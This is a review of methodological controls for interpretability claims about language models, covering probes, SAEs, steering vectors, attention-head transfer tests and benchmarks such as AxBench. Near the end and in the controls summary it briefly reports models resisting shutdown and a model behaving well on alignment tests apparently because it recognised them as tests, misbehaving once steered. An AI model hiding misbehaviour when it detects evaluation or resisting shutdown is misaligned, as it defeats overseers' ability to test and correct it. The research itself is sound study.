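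Other studies suggest that it is harder to keep a model both accurate and in the user's language when its reasoning must be in that language too. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language. The share of reasoning in that language rose from 46% to 98%, while accuracy on competition math fell from 26% to 17%. On the easier MGSM benchmark, accuracy rose slightly.

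In *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a small Qwen model got 4.8% of problems right when it reasoned in Swahili and 48.0% when it reasoned in English before answering in Swahili. But only 29.6% of its responses passed the strict test for being in Swahili.

### Evidence for shared reasoning

Other work supports the idea that models share some reasoning across languages. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) took a model trained to reason in French and replaced some of its middle layers with those of a version trained to reason in English. Accuracy improved. The paper also measured the language of the reasoning, which stayed almost entirely in French as long as the swap didn't extend beyond layer 22, so a switch to English can't explain this result.

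*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) studied models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Making the middle layers use the experts they favored for English improved performance in other languages. Both studies support the view that languages partly share a process in the middle layers. Neither shows that language information interferes with that process, because using better layers or experts could help without removing any language information.

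### Language or script

A related claim is that models contain units dedicated to particular languages. A unit here is either a single neuron or an SAE feature. To find such units, researchers measure how often each one is active in each language, rescale these rates so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the rescaled rate for language k. A unit that is active only for Hindi has zero entropy, and one that is equally active for all languages has maximum entropy. Units with low entropy count as language units.

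Hindi differs from English in its script as well as its words and grammar, so a "Hindi" unit might detect only Hindi letters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by rewriting texts in Latin letters. They identified the language units separately for the original and rewritten texts, then measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

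The overlap was about 0.11 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.25 in one with 8 billion. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which breaks the grammar but keeps the script, left an overlap of about 0.60. The rewritten texts also shared almost no units with English, so the models weren't treating them as English.

Poor understanding of the rewritten text can't fully explain the low overlap. The larger Llama translated Russian into English almost as well from Latin letters as from Cyrillic, scoring 0.67 with Latin letters and 0.75 with Cyrillic on a measure of similarity to a human translation. For Japanese, though, switching to Latin letters lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.14, so poor understanding may explain part of the low overlap for some languages.

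Tokens are a more serious confound. Rewriting a text in another script changes nearly all of its tokens, while shuffling its words mostly keeps them. Verma and colleagues reply that the overlap stays low in the middle layers, far from the input. This makes a simple effect of the input tokens less likely, but it doesn't separate script from spelling. Removing the accents from the Latin version of Hindi produced a largely different set of units, even though the script stayed the same. The experiment refutes the claim that these units respond to a language however it is written, but "script units" may be too specific a name.

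Another apparent improvement in the same study was really a change of language. In the smaller Llama, the researchers replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi script with their averages on English text. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, fell to 31% of its original value. When the researchers read the output, they found that the model had often switched from Hindi to fluent English.

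Verma and colleagues studied individual units, so we can't tell from their result what Zhao's subspace represents. Running the same Hindi math problems in Devanagari and in Latin letters would help answer that. If the two versions differ along the subspace about as much as Hindi and English do, the subspace represents the written form at least as much as the language.

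## Controls that a claim about internals should pass

Most of the controls in the previous cases needed only new text. The table lists six of them, with the rival explanation each can rule out.

| Control | Rival it excludes | Cost | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue without the property | The signal follows a word, format or style that usually accompanies the property | A template, or a few hundred rewritten texts | A probe or feature detects a concept |
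| Property without the cue | The signal appears only with that cue | Higher, because someone must write the texts and check them | A probe or feature detects a concept, or only a word |
| Several wordings | The result depends on one phrasing or order | One more run per wording | A model has a drive, runs an algorithm, or has more of some property than another model |
| Unrelated question under the same intervention | The intervention changes answers in general | A few questions, plus access to the altered model | A model reports or uses a state that researchers put into it |
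| Text-only baseline | Anyone could infer the answer from the text | A simple classifier, or another model's answers | A tool reveals something beyond the text |
| Prompt that produces the same effect | The edit works by a more ordinary route | A new prompt and a second measure of the output | An edit to activations helps for the stated reason |

All eight cases involved at least one of these controls. Inserting words such as "wait" activated supposed reasoning features, and adding "Banana" or "Shed" caused errors in an unsupervised truth probe. One experiment on evaluation awareness used prompts that looked like tests but weren't, along with tests that lacked the usual format. Rewording the instructions changed how often models resisted shutdown, and reordering the examples in a prompt changed the answers of models that were supposedly running gradient descent. Some models that reported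 injected thoughts also became more willing to agree that 1+1=3. Language models given only the text did about as well as verbalizers. English examples usually raised math scores more than removing language from the activations did.

### A worked example: a probe for sarcasm

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 400 sarcastic and 400 sincere restaurant reviews. On new reviews from the same sources, it labels 94% of the sarcastic ones and 6% of the sincere ones as sarcastic. The researcher claims that the model represents sarcasm and that the probe reads it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

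The text-only baseline is the quickest check. A classifier that only counts words gets 90% of the new reviews right, mostly based on "oh", "wow" and "thanks". This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

The researcher then writes 200 reviews of each of several kinds:

| Reviews | Example | Labeled sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise | "The soup was perfect." | 6% |
| Sincere praise with the cue | "Oh wow, the soup was perfect." | 58% |
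| Sincere praise with a neutral opening | "Last night, the soup was perfect." | 7% |
| Sarcasm without the cue | "Lovely place to spend an hour waiting for cold soup." | 61% |
| Sincere mixed reviews | "Lovely place, but we waited an hour for cold soup." | 55% |

Adding "oh wow" to reviews raises the share that the probe labels sarcastic from 6% to 58%, while adding a neutral opening of the same length barely changes it. This refutes the claim that the probe responds only to sarcasm. But the probe also labels 61% of the sarcastic reviews without "oh wow" as sarcastic, so it isn't just detecting that phrase.

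The mixed reviews test another explanation, that the probe detects praise and complaint in the same sentence. They score 55%, 6 points below the sarcastic reviews, but with 200 reviews in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points. So the researcher doesn't yet have good evidence that the probe detects sarcasm rather than this mixture.

Five people each wrote 40 of the sarcastic reviews that lack the cue. The probe detects 88% of the first writer's reviews, and 70%, 62%, 50% and 35% of the others'. If the researcher had hired only the first writer, a claim about sarcasm in general would have looked much safer than it is.

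The researcher also claims that the model uses this direction to recognize sarcasm. Steering along it while the model reads sincere reviews moves the logit difference for "Is this review sarcastic?" from −3.0 to −1.0, which raises the probability of "yes" from 5% to 27%. But the same steering moves the logit difference for "Did the reviewer visit at lunchtime?" from −2.9 to −1.1. At most a tenth of the first shift is specific to sarcasm, so the increase in "yes" answers gives the claim almost no support.

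Finally, the researcher removes the direction, and the share of sarcastic complaints that the model correctly rates as negative rises from 70% to 82%. Sarcasm may have been interfering with the model's judgment, or the edit may just make the model call more reviews negative. Starting the prompt with "Most of these reviews are negative" raises the share to 83%, which suggests the second explanation. To test it, the researcher checks how often the model wrongly rates sincere praise as negative. The rate is 3% normally, 14% after the edit and 15% with the new prompt. The gain on sarcastic complaints therefore doesn't support the interference claim. The claim would have passed this control if the edit had left the ratings of sincere praise unchanged.

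The researcher can still say that the probe responds to something besides a few stock words, perhaps a clash between praise and complaint, and that its performance depends on the writer.

### Random directions of equal size

An edit to activations can change a model's behavior just by being large, so researchers compare it with other vectors of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering vectors with three other kinds: random vectors of the same length, vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors scaled to disrupt answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors moved behavior in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). All three other kinds had average effects near zero.

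For each comparison, the experiment sampled only 20 vectors. A standard way to turn such a comparison into a p-value is

p = (1 + number of comparison vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of comparison vectors)

With 20 vectors, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper therefore treats the comparison for any single setting as descriptive, though the average over 109 settings is much more convincing.

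Shuffled labels mattered more in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studied a direction meant to represent a cue in the prompt. Removing this direction from a Llama model had a clearly larger effect than removing a random one, but a direction made the same way with shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Shuffled labels were therefore a stricter control than a random direction, as were the two sentences about a book in the tests of GLM-5.

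Whether a steering vector's effect is specific to its task can vary between models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Llama to translate into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs in the past tense. They compared each vector's effect with the effect of copying in activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. Llama's vector had 82% of the copying effect, and comparison vectors of equal size had at most 9%. Qwen's vector had 54%, which would have looked specific to the task if the only control had been a random vector of the same size, at 18%, but other structured vectors of that size had 61 to 67%.

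*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. A vector for Paris should make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither. Researchers should also choose the vector using one set of texts and score it on another.

### Untrained networks

Comparison with an untrained network undermined the similarity scores in the debate over gradient descent, and it has raised equally serious problems for sparse autoencoders.

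Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it. To score the features, they marked tokens in other texts and asked a language model to judge from the description whether the feature activated on the marked tokens. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

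A further control replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows that the scoring method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to find. A random network still produces different activations for "soup" and "waiter", and an SAE can learn a feature that captures this difference and receives a sensible label.

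However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely include a random network and measure how abstract the features are. Their result shows that a good score for a feature's label can't establish that the feature is meaningful, though features from trained models may still be meaningful.

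In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Two of the team, Galichin and Dontsov, had earlier proposed the reasoning features selected by ReasonScore. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit facts.

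One of the three baselines is only partly random, because each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a direction learned in training, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. The other two baselines fixed either the directions or the patterns that activate the features, but training could still adjust the rest.

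*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes these checks. Its title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish. The paper proposes running the whole method on many networks with randomized weights or shuffled labels and measuring how often it finds an explanation as good as the original one.

### Positive controls

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A model may therefore represent sarcasm even if an ordinary SAE has no feature for it.

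*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends testing methods on transformers compiled from known programs, so the right explanation is available in advance. These tests are good for finding faults in a method, but passing on a small compiled network is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large one trained on text.

### The transfer test for attention heads

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because disabling it harms a behavior, its activations contain relevant information, and putting those activations back restores the behavior. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a harder test. If a head carries the instruction "add", copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

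Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and five kinds of problem, including arithmetic, dates and clock times. The clearest example is a set of five heads in Qwen that matter for clock times:

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Disable the five heads | The right answer becomes about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of problem |
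| Decodability | Predict the kind of problem from the activations of selected heads | 77 to 91% accuracy across Qwen's problem types |
| Repair | Restore the leading head's own activations | Repairs 82% of the damage when restored in the prompt, 6% when restored in the answer |
| Transfer | Copy that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The addition answer becomes about 3.4 times more likely |

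A control casts doubt on the transfer's apparent success. Quirke also copied activations from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target but differed in surface details. This should not have favored the addition answer, yet it made that answer about 3.8 times more likely. (In natural logarithms, which the paper uses, the increase was 1.209 for the transfer and 1.338 for the control.) The head seems to have carried general context from the other prompt, which raised the scores of many candidate answers.

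Other controls used a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, or a random change of the same size. Quirke also required the copied activation to change which answer the model preferred, since a small rise in an unlikely answer's score doesn't mean the computation changed. None of the tested heads passed. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

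Two positive controls help interpret these failures. Adding a known function vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction three times. In one run, the model formed a compact internal state for the operation, and steering then overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random vector of equal size.

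So the method can transfer some states. But the main experiment tested whether an attention head in a full-sized model could override an explicit instruction, and neither control tested that. Quirke therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, and does not conclude that these models have no transferable state.

Shih and colleagues got a positive result in a related test. They trained a model to write down the state of a simple system after each move, then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the next state the model wrote followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers also changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited state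 rather than repeating an answer contained in the edit.

### How an input-level control can mislead

Rewriting a text nearly always changes more than one thing. Putting Hindi into Latin letters also changed almost every token, and adding "oh wow" to a review makes it longer. Even small changes can matter. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, give the example of a comma that looks meaningless to a person, though a model might have learned that a correctly placed comma usually comes before a correct answer to a math problem. The best protection is a second rewrite that makes the same incidental changes without adding the cue, such as the neutral opening in the sarcasm example.

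A control that finds nothing may just be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 6 points between the sarcastic and mixed reviews, the researcher would need this many of each:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

Quirke set a threshold of 30% in advance for a meaningful effect. In a test on problems such as (a + b) × c, steering Qwen toward the other operation produced that operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. The true rate could still be as high as 10.9%, but that is well below the threshold.

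Removing an effect doesn't identify its cause. Aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, clear instructions stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but several explanations of the resistance remained possible.

Two different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Shih and colleagues found that a function vector changed the next state in their task about 64% of the time, not much less often than their own edit did. But only 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activations where they had found the state. The two edits would have looked much alike to someone who saw only the model's answers. Likewise, a prompt that reproduces the effect of an edit may work quite differently inside the model.

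### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steering puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce.

A model has a limited vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position. Activations can vary continuously, which leaves gaps between the ones that prompts produce. If r(s) is the activation for prompt s and v is the steering vector, some other prompt s′ reproduces the steered state only if

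r(s) + λv = r(s′)

Suppose activations were single numbers and the only three prompts gave 1, 2.3 and 4.1. Adding 0.7 gives 1.7, 3.0 and 4.8, none of which any prompt produces. Adding exactly 1.3 would turn 1 into 2.3, but an ordinary steering vector has essentially no chance of producing an exact match. Mishra and colleagues show that even when someone chooses the vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

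They also looked for matching prompts in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. An algorithm that could recover a prompt from its normal activations failed at the first token on steered activations. In another experiment, they gave a model many examples in its prompt instead of steering it. With enough examples, it stopped refusing certain requests, as it did under steering, but its activations moved farther from the steered activations.

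A successful steering edit shows what a model can do when someone changes its activations. The model may never do this in ordinary use, and a user may not be able to cause the same behavior with text. Failing to find a prompt with the same effect therefore doesn't refute a claim about the edit. If such a prompt is found, it may still work in a different way from the edit.

But an exact match is a very strict standard. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations. Even "The soup was cold" and "The soup was cold!" put the model in different states, but that doesn't mean the model processes them by different mechanisms. The important question is whether a steered state is close enough to a natural one for the model to process it in the same way, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

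Shih and colleagues used steering vectors that were 77 times as large as the change prompts typically produce in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. When they shrank the vectors to natural size, most of the effect disappeared. Copying the natural activation into the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into all the remaining layers. These results come from only two settings, which the researchers picked because steering worked well there. Still, researchers who use steering as evidence should report how large their vectors are compared with the differences that prompts produce.

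### Which evidence to collect first

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is a behavioral science and should be treated as one. Researchers discovered few-shot learning and step-by-step reasoning by trying prompts, whereas in their view interpretability has mostly confirmed ideas people already had. They borrow three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. Prompting is best at the first level and interpretability at the third, and both can help at the second.

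One of their examples is a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models do much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. Researchers needed only prompts to find this clue to what the models learned. By contrast, they had to study the weights in detail to discover that small transformers can add numbers on a clock face by converting them into rotations.

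In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complicated only when these fail. The recommendation partly reflects the team's experience with SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations, but learned much more when it tried them on practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built from SAE features to generalize better than ordinary probes, and they mostly didn't.

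The largest direct comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

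Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. For detection, each method had to pick out texts that contained the concept. Some of the other texts used a related word in a different sense, so they had the cue but not the property.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
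| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Word counts detected concepts almost as well as the best method, although a language model had written the texts, which may have made their vocabulary unusually predictable. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily control it.

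Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found that editing activations often made responses less coherent and worked less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs against the AxBench result. They chose and labeled features using tagged posts from Stack Exchange forums and tuned the steering strength for each one. The features did nearly as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, did in the original benchmark, but prompting was still better. This suggests that poor labels caused much of the original failure, as Wu and colleagues had suspected, though the two studies tested different concepts.

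AxBench ranks tools for control and detection, so its steering scores can't refute a mechanistic claim. Asking a model to talk about baseball steers it better than activating a baseball feature does, but the feature may still represent baseball. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related complaint that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals selects for work that beats the baseline, whether or not it leads to any understanding. That is a good argument against using such comparisons to decide which research should continue, but they are still needed to test claims that an internal tool revealed something new.

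The case for examining a model's internals first is strongest when its behavior can't be trusted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that behavioral tests show what models do but not how or why. It also rates four common families of interpretability methods and finds that none fully meets its standards for falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction.

The DeepMind post uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognized them. When Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness, the misbehavior rate rose to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would probably still have found no misbehavior. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods, so the example supports both examining a model's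 internals and trying simple methods first.

A model that recognizes tests could also recognize an input-level control, because an odd sentence about shutdown or bananas may look like a test too. If this is a serious possibility, researchers need internal evidence early, but that evidence has to pass its own controls.
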